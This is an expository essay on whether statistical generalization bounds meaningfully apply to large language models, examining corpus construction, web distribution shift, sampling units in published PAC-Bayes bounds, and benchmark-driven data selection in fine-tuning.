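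In the last step, the team drew a curve for each web topic that sets how many times to repeat a document based on its quality score, up to a maximum of seven. In one published example, the bottom 40% of documents are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. Seven copies of a page count seven times in the average loss but contribute only one independent document, so treating them as seven draws in a bound overstates the sample size.

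### A second corpus for the end of training

After pretraining, Olmo 3 was trained on 99.95 billion tokens from a new pool of 2.19 trillion, in a stage the team calls midtraining. High-quality Common Crawl pages make up only 22.5% of those tokens. About 58% come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. Language models wrote or rewrote most of this synthetic text, which consists of mathematics problems, Python code, questions with answers, and step-by-step reasoning.

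The sampling unit is especially hard to choose for synthetic data. For one dataset, the team generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training examples in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, then added solutions written in code and conversations about those solutions. The resulting 1.14 billion tokens all derive from the 7,500 examples, so anyone who wants to generalise to new kinds of problem has at most 7,500 independent draws, and fewer if the original examples resemble one another.

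Test scores guided the selection here too. To assess a candidate dataset, the team usually continued training a model on an even mix of 5 billion tokens from the dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text. For mathematics, they considered 25 sources in 80 such trials and kept five. They also ran five rounds of full-sized trials, revising the mix between rounds. The average score on their main suite rose from 49.7 in the first round to 50.7 in the third and 53.1 in the fifth.

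The corpus's builders could have chosen a different mix. One trial mix that leaned towards mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics and 65.9 on question answering. Another that leaned towards question answering scored 27.5 and 72.5. The final mix scored 57.3 and 73.1. Someone who valued mathematics more would have had reason to pick the first mix, and the "training distribution" would then have been different.

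A benchmark used to help choose the training data is no longer an independent test of the resulting model. Ettinger and colleagues removed midtraining text that matched benchmark questions, which makes it less likely that the model had memorised answers. This filtering doesn't undo the effect of selecting the best-scoring of several data mixes, so they also kept four benchmarks out of development.

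Midtraining changes the distribution that the training data are drawn from, and is followed by a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. Pooling the tokens from all stages would define a single distribution, but midtraining would have less than 2% of the weight despite its large effect on the model. In one trial, training on a mixture that included 5.6 billion tokens of rewritten mathematical web pages raised the score on MATH by 18.5 points. A guarantee for the pooled distribution would therefore imply almost nothing about the kind of text the model trained on near the end.

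The mixture can also change during pretraining. In *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) sample all documents with equal probability for the first 20% of pretraining, then reset the weights of the data sources, and do so again whenever a new dataset arrives. To choose the weights, they briefly train a small add-on to the current model on each source, blend the add-ons in different proportions and use the proportions that work best. On models with up to 530 million parameters, this improved average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 6.3% over training without mixing. The weights therefore depend on the model being trained, though much less than the data do in reinforcement learning.

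### One archive, many distributions

Teams that clean Common Crawl in similar ways still produce datasets that a classifier can often tell apart, which is some evidence against a natural "web distribution" behind the archive. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a transformer with 160 million parameters to identify which of three popular datasets, C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb, a text came from. The makers of all three filtered Common Crawl by language, applied simple quality rules and removed duplicates. On 8,192 new texts from each dataset, the classifier was 74.8% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

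With only C4 and FineWeb to choose from, classification accuracy was 87.4%. The total variation distance is at least 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy, so the distance between the two corpora is at least about 0.75, with a sampling error of around 0.01. Two machine-learning researchers, given 100 texts to sort and unlimited time, averaged 63%. Human readers miss most of the difference, but it still counts toward the theorem's bound. If somebody had certified a model's risk on C4 at 11.9%, as in the worked example, the upper bound on its risk on FineWeb would be at least 87%.

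Some of the difference is superficial. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and similar formatting from both datasets, accuracy fell to 72.4%, which still implies a distance of at least 0.45. When they had a language model rewrite the texts with as little formatting as possible, it fell to 66.0%. A classifier that used only word counts reached 63.5%. C4 also comes from a single crawl in April 2019, so part of the gap may reflect the date rather than the recipe, and its texts are shorter on average, which may have helped the classifier. These are all real differences between the distributions, but some, such as line breaks, may hardly affect a model's accuracy on factual questions. The 87% is a worst case, and a direct test on FineWeb would probably give a much lower figure.

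Heavier filtering makes the datasets easier to tell apart. DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu use classifiers to select high-quality or educational pages. The classifier that identifies a text's source dataset was right between 85% and 94% of the time on these two and a third, less heavily filtered dataset. The choice of dataset also affects what models write. Mansour and Heckel had models pretrained on DCLM-Baseline, RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu generate random text. A classifier trained only on the original datasets identified the right one for 89% of the generated texts.

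### The web changes while developers collect it

The same recipe produces a different corpus as the web changes. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. Open Pangram, a model for detecting AI-written text, flagged about 1% of pages in 2021 and 2022 and 10% in July 2026. It flagged 35% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl that had a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

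In 2026 the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com domains as AI-written, 4.6% on .org domains and about 1% on .edu and .gov domains. A developer who favoured university sites would therefore collect far less AI-written text than one who used the crawl without reweighting it.

The 1% that the detector flagged before ChatGPT consists largely of false alarms, since a more accurate commercial version from the same company found very little AI text in those years. The Pew Research Center reports that the two versions agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages. Most pages contain no AI text, so two detectors that flagged pages at random at the same rates would agree on about 90%. Pew's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. The 35% figure is also less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset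 of the web.

These errors matter a great deal for claims about who wrote a page, but much less for whether the distribution changed. Open Pangram has a definite probability of flagging a random page from each crawl, even if it is sometimes wrong about the author. That probability rose from about 0.01 to 0.10, so the total variation distance between English pages in the early crawls and in the latest one is at least about 0.09. The distance is probably much larger, since this counts only one kind of change. Pew's researchers drew the pages at random themselves, so their estimate for each crawl is design-based, but it doesn't cover the parts of the web that Common Crawl misses.

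Website owners have limited what Common Crawl can collect by using a file called robots.txt to ask its crawler to stay away, a request it obeys. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected these files from the million most visited websites and found that 9.5% of the sites excluded Common Crawl's crawler entirely. News outlets were unusually likely to exclude OpenAI's crawler. Of those that a media-rating site judged highly factual, 55.4% did so, compared with 3.7% of those it judged to have low factual accuracy.

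In FineWeb, the share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Blocking may explain part of the fall, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not separate it from other changes in the web. They found no general decline in quality. The share of FineWeb that scored high enough on educational value to qualify for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

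They also found that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens that Common Crawl collected before 2024 come from domains that now bar its crawler from those pages. Developers can still train on the archived copies, but a new crawl could not collect them again. Crawls also vary in size. The July 2025 crawl had 39 million registered domains (Vaughan, 2025, *July 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*), 18% more than the August 2026 crawl.

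Olmo 3's corpus doesn't represent the web on any single date either. Its Wikipedia text stops in March 2023, its LaTeX papers in April 2023 and its mathematical web pages in September 2024. One midtraining source includes pages from June 2025.

### What a finished corpus settles

A defender of learning-theoretic guarantees can accept all of this and reply that it doesn't matter once the corpus exists. The finished mix is a finite set of documents that anyone can download. Its weights define a distribution exactly: pick a source with the stated probability, then pick a document from that source according to how many times it repeats. A computer can run this procedure any number of times. The fact that engineers chose the weights makes no difference, because a bound holds for any distribution.

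The finite-hypothesis bound covers every model at once, so the certificate still holds if a developer repeats documents, changes the weights halfway through training or finishes with a different corpus, provided the sample and the prior meet the usual conditions.

This reply is right about the first of the four conditions. A public corpus with stated weights is a stated population, as long as the developer says whether the certificate covers the pool, the pretraining mix, the midtraining mix or some combination. The second condition also requires choosing a unit, because the same files can be treated as a population of tokens, documents or whole websites.

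If the population is the finished corpus, filtering and deduplication do not affect the third condition, because the random draw comes after them. But the developer has to make that draw. Ettinger and colleagues included every mathematical web page that passed their quality threshold and used each one about 4.5 times. No pages from that source were left unseen, so the training loss on it, with the right weights, is the risk, and no theorem is needed to connect them. A bound is useful only if the developer trains on a random part of the population or sets some of it aside at random beforehand.

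Finding such a remainder later is hard. For *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) needed text that resembled the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, but had not been in it. For sources with a quality threshold, the unused text was systematically lower in quality, so they compared unused documents from just below the threshold with training documents from just above it. They also rejected any candidate that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the corpus, which eliminated every candidate from two of the sources. After further matching, a classifier that used only word counts could not tell the two sets apart. But for web text the comparison covered just 150 documents on each side, all near the threshold, so it is weak evidence about pages far above it.

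The corpus does not support the fourth condition, that future inputs follow the same law. Even new web pages put through the same filters and weights would come from a changed web. The detector flagged 4.7% of .com pages in the second half of 2024, when Olmo 3's crawls end, and about twice that share in 2026.

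## What published bounds for pretrained models take as the random draw

A finished corpus can serve as the population for a bound, but the bound still requires either random draws from that corpus or an assumption that the corpus is itself a random draw from something larger. Researchers have computed bounds for pretrained models by treating documents, chunks of text or single tokens as the draws. Smaller units give a tighter bound because a corpus contains more of them, but they also change what the bound covers.

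### Documents

In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues computed the first bounds for language models that beat random guessing. They used the finite-hypothesis bound and counted each document as one draw. Their main loss was bits per token, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over a document. Random guessing, which assigns equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, has a loss of 15.62 bits.

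This loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero, and the formula needs a loss with a finite range Δ. Lotfi and colleagues got around this with prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

p(token) = (1 − α) × p_model(token) + α / V

No token can then have a probability below α/V, and the range is Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α). With α = 0.1, that is 18.8 bits. A larger α narrows the range but makes the predictions worse, so the researchers tried several values and added the choice to the model's description length.

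The model's size was the other obstacle. For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and ordinary training, the bound was 70.76 bits, far worse than guessing. The researchers therefore trained a version that could move away from its random starting weights in at most 200,000 directions, and rounded the resulting numbers to a few possible values. This lowered the bound to 12.12 bits. But the restricted model's loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for the ordinary model, and it wrote strings of disconnected words, so it had no practical use.

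The paper describes the draw in two ways. Its main argument treats each document as a sample from the process that generated the corpus. In a note, the researchers explain that they sample documents independently from the dataset, and that independence depends on how the documents are sampled, not on what the dataset contains. The note is right about random sampling, but its population is the dataset rather than the process in the main argument.

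If the population is the dataset, a random number generator makes the draws independent, and the certificate covers only that dataset. A model trained on all of it needs no compression term, because its training loss is its risk. If the population is the process that produced the dataset, the compression term is necessary, but no random number generator can make the documents independent. The dataset here was OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and people tend to share many pages about one event at the same time. A certificate for that process is model-based and depends on an assumption about Reddit and the web.

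The estimate of the training loss is design-based either way. With 10,000 randomly chosen documents, its margin is about 0.23 bits at α = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

### Chunks of a fixed dataset

GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so developers usually train such models on chunks of that length. Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds that treat each chunk as a random draw, which gives about 8.8 million draws from OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens. They acknowledge that two chunks from the same document are not independent samples from the process that generated the corpus. They therefore reinterpret the bound so that its randomness comes from picking sequences out of a fixed, finite dataset, which they form by joining the documents end to end.

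The best chunk-level bound was 12.09 bits, almost the same as the 12.12 bits for documents, because the number of draws is similar. The document-level bound, on the main argument's reading, applies to new documents from the same process, while the chunk-level bound applies only to chunks of OpenWebText. An unseen chunk may come from the middle of an article whose opening the model trained on, so a good score on it is weaker evidence about other articles.

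Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, also get their independent draws by cutting text into chunks and sampling them uniformly from a dataset. They leave the language model unchanged and attach a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the model's internal state as a short list of active features. Their bound depends on the set of features in use, about 10,000, rather than on billions of weights. With about 50,000 samples, it guaranteed better performance than random guessing for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B.

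The researchers freeze the language model before drawing those samples from held-out data. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model's loss would give a tighter bound. With 50,000 chunks and a loss range of 18.8 bits, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.10 bits, while choosing 10,000 features from a dictionary of 20,000 would add about 7.7 bits by their measure. They accept the looser bound because they want to connect generalization to the sparsity of the model's representations. But the certificate is valid because the held-out chunks are chosen at random, and it would be equally valid for a frozen model with no sparse structure.

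### Tokens and fair bets

A corpus contains far more tokens than documents, but the tokens in a document depend on one another. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens as data points without assuming that they are independent. It uses a martingale, a running total whose expected next change is zero whatever has happened so far. For example, the winnings of a gambler who makes only fair bets are a martingale. The gambler may choose each bet after seeing the earlier results, so the bets are not independent. If the size of each bet is limited, Azuma's inequality still gives an upper limit on the probability that the average gain per bet is far from zero, and that limit is very small after many bets.

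To turn text into fair bets, fix a model h and go through the corpus one token at a time. Before each token, take the loss that h would have on average if the next token came from its true law given the text so far. Then subtract the loss that h actually has on the token that follows. The difference has an expected value of zero, whatever the earlier text was. If the loss has range Δ, Azuma's inequality says that the average of m such differences exceeds t with a probability of at most exp(−2mt²/Δ²). Hoeffding's inequality gives the same expression for independent draws, so the rest of the proof follows the finite-hypothesis bound. Each model gets a share P(h) × δ of the failure probability, and the shares add up to no more than δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

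(1/m) Σ E[ −log₂ p_h(Xᵢ | x_<i) | x_<i ] ≤ −(1/m) Σ log₂ p_h(xᵢ | x_<i) + Δ × √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / (2m) )

Here x_<i is the actual text before position i, xᵢ is the token that actually follows and Xᵢ is a fresh draw of that token. The right-hand side contains the training loss and the usual penalty. (The paper lets the range vary from token to token and uses its root mean square.)

The left-hand side measures how well the model would do if the next token were redrawn while the tokens before it stayed the same, averaged over every position in the corpus. For example, if the corpus contains "She poured the tea into a cup", the redrawn last word might be "mug" or "flask". This average is not the risk R(h). Lotfi and colleagues state that the bound covers contexts from the training data with redrawn next tokens, but not different contexts.

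This limit matters for a narrow corpus, such as 1,000 long articles about cooking. The sample size in the theorem is the number of tokens, which is in the millions, so the bound can be tight. It would be almost as tight for a model with an extra rule that makes it write nonsense whenever a text is about law, because the rule takes few bits to write down and never applies to the corpus.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the redrawn-token loss is still informative. Many contexts allow several plausible next tokens, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model that had merely memorized the corpus would do badly on a redraw. They also compared this loss with performance on other tasks. Nobody can sample from the true distribution of English, so they redrew tokens in fixed contexts from Meta's LLaMA2-7B instead. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the resulting loss had a correlation of 97.9% with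 average accuracy on other language tasks and 99.1% with average perplexity. But all of these measures improve with model size, and with only four models, almost anything else that improves with size would have correlated about as well. The correlations also don't close the theorem's gap between seen and new contexts.

The researchers considered a design-based alternative, in which a developer could list every pair of a context and its next token, train on a random subset, and use the theorem for independent draws to bound the average loss over the whole list. They rejected this because it would change how developers train models, and because the bound would cover only pairs collected in advance.

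### What the choice of unit does to the number

Counting tokens allowed Lotfi and colleagues to certify models that people actually use. They took public models with ordinary training and rounded the weights to a few bits each. GPT-2 Small now had a bound of 7.61 bits and wrote coherent text. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, they measured the loss on tokens from Amber, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Random guessing among these models' tokens gives 14.97 bits, and the bounds were all well below it:

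| LLaMA2 size | Base, 2 bits per weight | Chat, 2 bits per weight | Base, 4 bits per weight | Chat, 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.28 | 4.54 | 4.49 | 4.83 |
| 13 billion | 4.52 | 4.77 | 4.96 | 5.27 |
| 70 billion | 6.14 | 6.40 | 7.33 | 7.68 |

A shorter summary in the same paper gives 6.39 bits for the 70-billion-parameter base model. The error rates beside that figure are the chat version's, so the summary probably lists the wrong model.

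The result for the largest model depends almost entirely on whether tokens or documents count as the random draws. Seventy billion weights at 2 bits each take 140 billion bits, or about 97 billion after multiplying by ln 2. Dividing by twice the 1.2 trillion tokens gives 0.040, and the square root is about 0.20. With a loss range of about 18 bits, the penalty is 3.6 bits. If the draws were documents of 1,000 tokens each, the same text would provide only 1.2 billion draws. For the same model, the square root would rise to about 6.4 and the penalty to about 115 bits, more than seven times the loss from random guessing.

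Larger models predict better but have looser bounds here, because they take more bits to describe. The chat versions, which Meta fine-tuned for dialogue, have looser bounds than the base models of the same size. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for dialogue hurts next-token prediction. That finding applies to text like Amber's, which includes Wikipedia, code from GitHub and filtered web pages, and not to how well the chat versions answer questions.

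It is also unclear how much of the penalty was necessary. Lotfi and colleagues did not know which data Meta had used, but they point out that the bound holds anyway because it covers every model, wherever its weights came from. If LLaMA2 had never seen Amber, a test on 10,000 random tokens would have estimated its average loss on Amber to within about 0.2 bits. The 3.6-bit penalty accounts for the possibility that the model had already seen the text, which was quite likely because Amber consists of public collections.

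### A tighter bound on the same quantity

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the same average over redrawn tokens more tightly. Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss, so it allows for the worst case at every token, though most losses vary much less. Freedman's inequality uses the variance, but the variance depends on the unknown true distribution of the next token. Finzi and colleagues replace the unknown average loss with the loss that would be expected if the model's own predictions were correct. They compute this before each token, then measure how far the actual losses stray from it.

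Let C be the length of the model's description in nats (units of about 1.44 bits) divided by the number of training tokens. Azuma's inequality gives a gap proportional to √C. The new inequality gives

gap ≤ Δ × C + Σ × √C

where Σ measures the variation in the loss. When C is small, C is much smaller than √C, so the large factor Δ does less damage. After the researchers add the costs of smoothing and of rounding the weights, the bound becomes

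redrawn-token loss ≤ training loss + C × ln V + Σ × √C + √(2C) + rounding cost

They work through a typical case with one parameter for every 20 training tokens, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so ln V is about 11 and C is about 1/9. The terms are then about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, which add up to roughly 1.8 nats per token. Azuma's inequality would give about 3 at the same complexity. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats means the correct token typically gets a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3.8 means about 2%. The bound is far from vacuous, but the model could still be much worse than its training loss indicates.

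To test the bound on real models, Finzi and colleagues needed both the weights and the full training data, so they used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the Pile, the public dataset they were trained on. They picked training checkpoints with about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computing, and rounded the weights to 4 bits. They dropped the largest model because the rounding failed, and interpolated the values for the two smallest. The bound improved with scale, as the training loss did. With the number of bits per parameter fixed, its two largest terms, C × ln V and √(2C), did not shrink as the models grew. A separate argument, based on how much information a model takes in during training, suggests that they would shrink for larger models.

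Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds limit only the token-by-token gap over the training contexts. They find it intuitive that a model that does well there should also do well on whole new sequences, but say this step still needs to be understood. They also suggest that bounding the difference in quality between model-generated and natural text may be more useful.

### Theories that write down the law

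Other researchers assume a particular distribution and prove theorems about it, which avoids the question of which distribution produced the corpus. Their assumptions show what properties text would need for the usual notion of risk to apply to new contexts as well.

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, assume that the data are N independent sequences of T tokens each, and that every token depends on at most the previous ρ tokens. Such a sequence is a Markov process with finite memory. Their main theorem bounds the gap between test and training loss, averaged over all possible draws of the data:

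expected gap ≤ (2B(1 + 2ρ) + ln d) × √( τ × I / (2NT) )

Here d is the vocabulary size, B is a cap on the model's output scores, and I is the mutual information between the training data and the model, which measures how much the model depends on the particular data it saw. The factor τ comes from the mixing time, the number of steps before the process's starting point hardly matters. For independent tokens, τ is 4. If the effect of the starting point takes 1,000 tokens to fall to a total variation distance of 0.1, τ could be nearly 4,500, and about 1,100 tokens would then count as one independent token in the formula.

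A refined version removes the factor 1 + 2ρ but uses the mixing time τ of the last ρ tokens taken together. Those tokens can't all be new until ρ steps have passed, so τ is at least 4ρ. For a model that reads 1,024 tokens, each stretch of 1,024 tokens therefore counts as at most one independent token, so the random draw is again something like a chunk.

A real document may depend on its beginning all the way through. A page that begins in French normally ends in French, and a novel keeps its main characters. If the mixing time is longer than the document, having more tokens in it hardly tightens the bound, which depends mainly on the number of independent sequences. Kavian and colleagues trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with contexts from 2 to 128 tokens. Longer contexts lowered the test loss over most of the range and widened the gap between test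 and training loss, in line with the theory. The researchers say the experiment does not check the bound numerically, because the trained models were more complex than those in their theorems.

In *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026) let each token depend on an unlimited number of earlier ones. Their general result assumes that the source is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time, and ergodic, meaning that averages along one long sequence converge to the averages under its probability law. They suggest thinking of the source as a sequence of tokens on the internet, but a stationary source would not show the rise in AI-written pages that the Pew Research Center measured.

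In their other setting, Akman and colleagues drop stationarity but assume that a hidden process with finitely many states produces the tokens. The loss of accuracy from reading only the last M tokens then shrinks in proportion to a^(M/N), where a is between 0 and 1 and N is the order of the hidden process. If a is 0.5 and N is 10, reading 100 tokens leaves a factor of about 0.001. The result requires every observation to be possible in every hidden state. They also train their transformers with methods from control theory rather than the gradient descent that developers use.

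The two theories described so far treat text as a single kind of process. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) give each document its own topic by drawing a random "context function" for it. Each token then depends on the last few tokens through both the rules that all documents share and the document's own function. For instance, the function for an evening with friends makes "beer" more likely after "We went to a nearby bar" than it would be in other documents. The documents are i.i.d., so the document is again the sampling unit, and the error falls as the number of documents and their length grow.

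Kong and colleagues say that their law is not meant for generating text, because it keeps all scores within fixed limits, whereas in real text most tokens have almost no chance of appearing next. If scores had to stay between −3 and 3, the most likely token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a probability of at most 0.8%, even after "Yesterday, the weather". Wider limits would reduce this problem, but their effect is hidden in the theorem's constants. The theorem also covers only the prediction of the last token in each document, while developers train on all of them.

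*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves a guarantee for inputs longer than any in training, which the standard theorems cannot provide. A teacher transformer labels random strings, and a student learns to reproduce the labels exactly. If the training strings are long enough to show everything the teacher can do, the student's error stays small on strings of any greater length.

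Henry and colleagues show that using longer training strings can help far more than using additional ones. With an alphabet of two letters and a teacher whose full behaviour may need 10 informative steps to appear, raising the maximum string length from 10 to 20 letters reduces the number of samples their theorem requires by a factor of about 600. The result assumes that every string up to the maximum length is equally likely, though they extend it to some other distributions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ strings of five words, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so a uniform draw would hardly ever produce a sentence.

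### Redrawing a word that somebody wrote once

All of these theories specify the law of the text in their assumptions, so drawing the next token again has an exact meaning. The token-level certificates for LLaMA2 and Pythia require the same operation on text that people wrote once. The martingale theorem holds for any law over the whole stream of text, but the meaning of its left-hand side depends on that law. It treats the entire corpus, all 1.2 trillion tokens in Amber's case, as a single draw from the law.

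The law could describe a developer who picks documents at random from a finite corpus. Redrawing the word after "She poured the tea into a" would then mean finding every document in the corpus that matches this one from its first word up to that point, and picking one at random. After a dozen words, usually only one document matches, especially if the corpus has been deduplicated. The redraw then returns the original word, "cup", and the left-hand side is close to the training loss. The certificate is true but guarantees almost nothing beyond what the developer has already measured.

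More often, people have in mind what the writer might have written instead. The probability of "mug" then depends on what is held fixed. If the writer was describing a cup on the table in front of her, "cup" was nearly certain. If only the words on the page are held fixed, other writers in other kitchens count too. Suppose the model gives "cup" a probability of 60%, "mug" 30% and "flask" 1%. The expected loss at this position is 0.7 bits if "cup" was certain, and 2.2 bits if the true probabilities were 50% for "cup", 30% for "mug" and 20% for "flask". The theorem holds under either distribution and gives the same upper bound on the average over the corpus, so it can't be used to determine which loss is the real one. Höltgen and Williamson's objection to the true probability of a borrower's default applies here too, since a long context, like an unusual borrower, may have occurred only once.

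Followers of de Finetti can treat the probability law as their own forecasts of each next word, and this theorem doesn't require them to regard the documents as exchangeable. But two people with different forecasts would be talking about different averages, and neither could tell from the corpus who was right.

The way developers build a corpus complicates the second reading further. Quality filters judge whole documents, so a page is in the corpus only if its later sentences also passed. The distribution of the next word is therefore conditional on the finished page passing the filters, and it differs slightly for each set of filters. Developers also repeat good documents. Once the first copy is in the stream, the words of the second are nearly certain, so a redraw would give the same words, but the theorem still counts all of them in m.

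Some training text has a next-token distribution that can be sampled. When a language model generates training text by sampling, anyone with its weights and the original prompt can return to any point in the text and draw the next token again. Much of Olmo 3's midtraining data was generated this way. A token-level bound for such text would have a precise meaning, but it would describe how well the newly trained model predicts the generating model's tokens, in contexts that the generating model produced.

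Protein data match the theorem's setting more closely than most human writing does. Lotfi and colleagues also computed token-level bounds for models of antibodies, whose sequences are made of 20 amino acids. They trained these models on about 908,000 families of related antibodies from immune systems, each with at least 25 members. Related antibodies often start with the same amino acids and then differ, so the data contain alternatives for many of the next tokens. The best bound was 1.62 bits, against 4.86 for random guessing. Biologists who design antibodies often start from an existing sequence and change some of its amino acids, so a guarantee for known contexts is close to what they need. However, the theorem's distribution is still that of the immune systems that produced the data, and a biologist may be looking for a mutation that they rarely make.

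## Fine-tuning sets chosen by people and models

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers fine-tune it to do both. An instruction set pairs prompts with good responses for the model to imitate. A preference set gives two responses to each prompt, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Developers can hire people to write prompts, generate them with other models, or take them from logs of real conversations. Because the sets are small, developers can filter and rearrange them much more carefully than a web corpus.

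### Olmo 3's instruction and preference sets

Ettinger and colleagues published the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 along with the models. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 2.27 million instruction examples. Only 3.7% of these use prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. About 72% are problems in mathematics, science and programming. The team generated another 223,123 prompts, each built around a persona and containing constraints that a program can check.

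QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, models from two other companies, wrote most of the responses. The team discarded reasoning that stopped midway, code that failed its tests and text that mentioned other model developers. They also removed some or all examples on topics they considered irrelevant, such as requests for images and excessive greetings. Users do send such messages, so the team knowingly made the set less representative of what users send.

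For the preference set, the team collected 200,000 prompts and took the better response to each from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They wanted a large contrast in quality rather than a sample of any one system's answers. Training a model to imitate the better responses lowered its average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while training it to prefer those responses to the weaker model's raised the score to 72.9.

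Olmo 3 also has an "Instruct" version, which answers without written reasoning. To teach it to use software tools, the team included 200,000 conversations in which language models wrote all of the user requests, tool outputs and assistant replies. In the Instruct version's preference set, the team capped WildChat at 35% of the prompts, apparently because of what they saw when reading WildChat prompts, according to a footnote.

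The team also selected prompts for difficulty. Before training the 7-billion-parameter Think model with reinforcement learning, they generated eight responses to each prompt and dropped every prompt that the model solved at least six times. The model therefore has a lower success rate on the remaining prompts than on the sources they came from.

These sets meet only the first of the four conditions for a certificate, in the narrow sense that the published examples, like the pretraining corpus, can serve as a finite population. The sampling unit is unclear, because the largest mathematics source has 752,997 examples but only about 47,000 distinct problems, each repeated about 16 times with different responses. Nobody drew the examples at random from a larger population. The team also removed some kinds of prompt because it did not want to train on them, so future inputs will not follow the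 same distribution.

### Choosing the data by test scores

Ettinger and colleagues used test scores to choose fine-tuning data, as developers also do in pretraining. They trained one model on 100,000 reasoning examples and each of the others on the same examples plus up to 100,000 more from a single category. They then compared the models on nine benchmarks. The average score was 39.2 for the starting mix and 47.3 with the most helpful addition. Each dataset helped on at least one benchmark, so they kept at least part of every one. They also used their benchmarks to choose learning rates, the amount of preference data and the final checkpoints, and then reported the finished models' scores on many of the same benchmarks.

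As in midtraining, they deleted examples that matched test questions, this time any that shared at least half of a question's eight-word sequences. This again does not remove the effect of selection.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions drawn at random from some population. For one model fixed in advance, the true error rate is at most 5.5 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. For the best of 20 candidates, the 5% failure probability is split equally among the candidates, which raises the margin to 7.7 points. If developers compare ten candidates in each of five rounds, and design each round after seeing which candidate won the previous one, they could end up with any of 100,000 models, and the margin grows to 12 points.

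The penalty for reusing a test grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. But this calculation works only if the winner of each round is the only information from the test that affects the developers' decisions. If developers read the failed questions and write new training examples about them, there are far more possible outcomes, and nobody can count them.

Some of the choices may have been based on noise in the scores. Across repeated runs of the same model, scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 points on MATH and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In the trials for the Instruct version, adding multilingual data raised the average score from 29.0 to 29.1, and adding code lowered it to 28.7.

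During development, the team used IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, and held out a harder test, IFBench. Between instruction training and the final 7-billion-parameter Think model, the IFEval score rose by 10.3 points and the IFBench score by 11.6. This is some reassurance that the gain did not come from tuning to IFEval's particular questions, which should have raised the IFBench score less. However, the reinforcement-learning prompts included constraints from IFBench's training portion, so the model had trained on questions of a similar type.

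### A certificate for fine-tuned judges

The theory fits a narrower task better. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives guarantees for judges, which are language models that decide whether a prompt and another model's response to it are safe. The paper defines the data distribution explicitly, by drawing a prompt from a prompt distribution and having a fixed generator write the response. The judge's risk is the probability that it labels such a pair incorrectly.

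This law depends on the generator's weights, its decoding settings (the rules for picking each token), its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and the distribution of users' prompts. Lamb and colleagues state that changing any of these produces a different law and requires recomputation. For a judge that is already trained, recomputing takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new law.

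They start from five existing safety models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, freeze the weights and train a small add-on called an adaptor. The smallest adaptor has one trainable number per layer. For a model with 32 layers, storing each number in 2 bits takes 64 bits and a shared scale takes 16 more, for a total of 80 bits, the size of ten characters of plain text.

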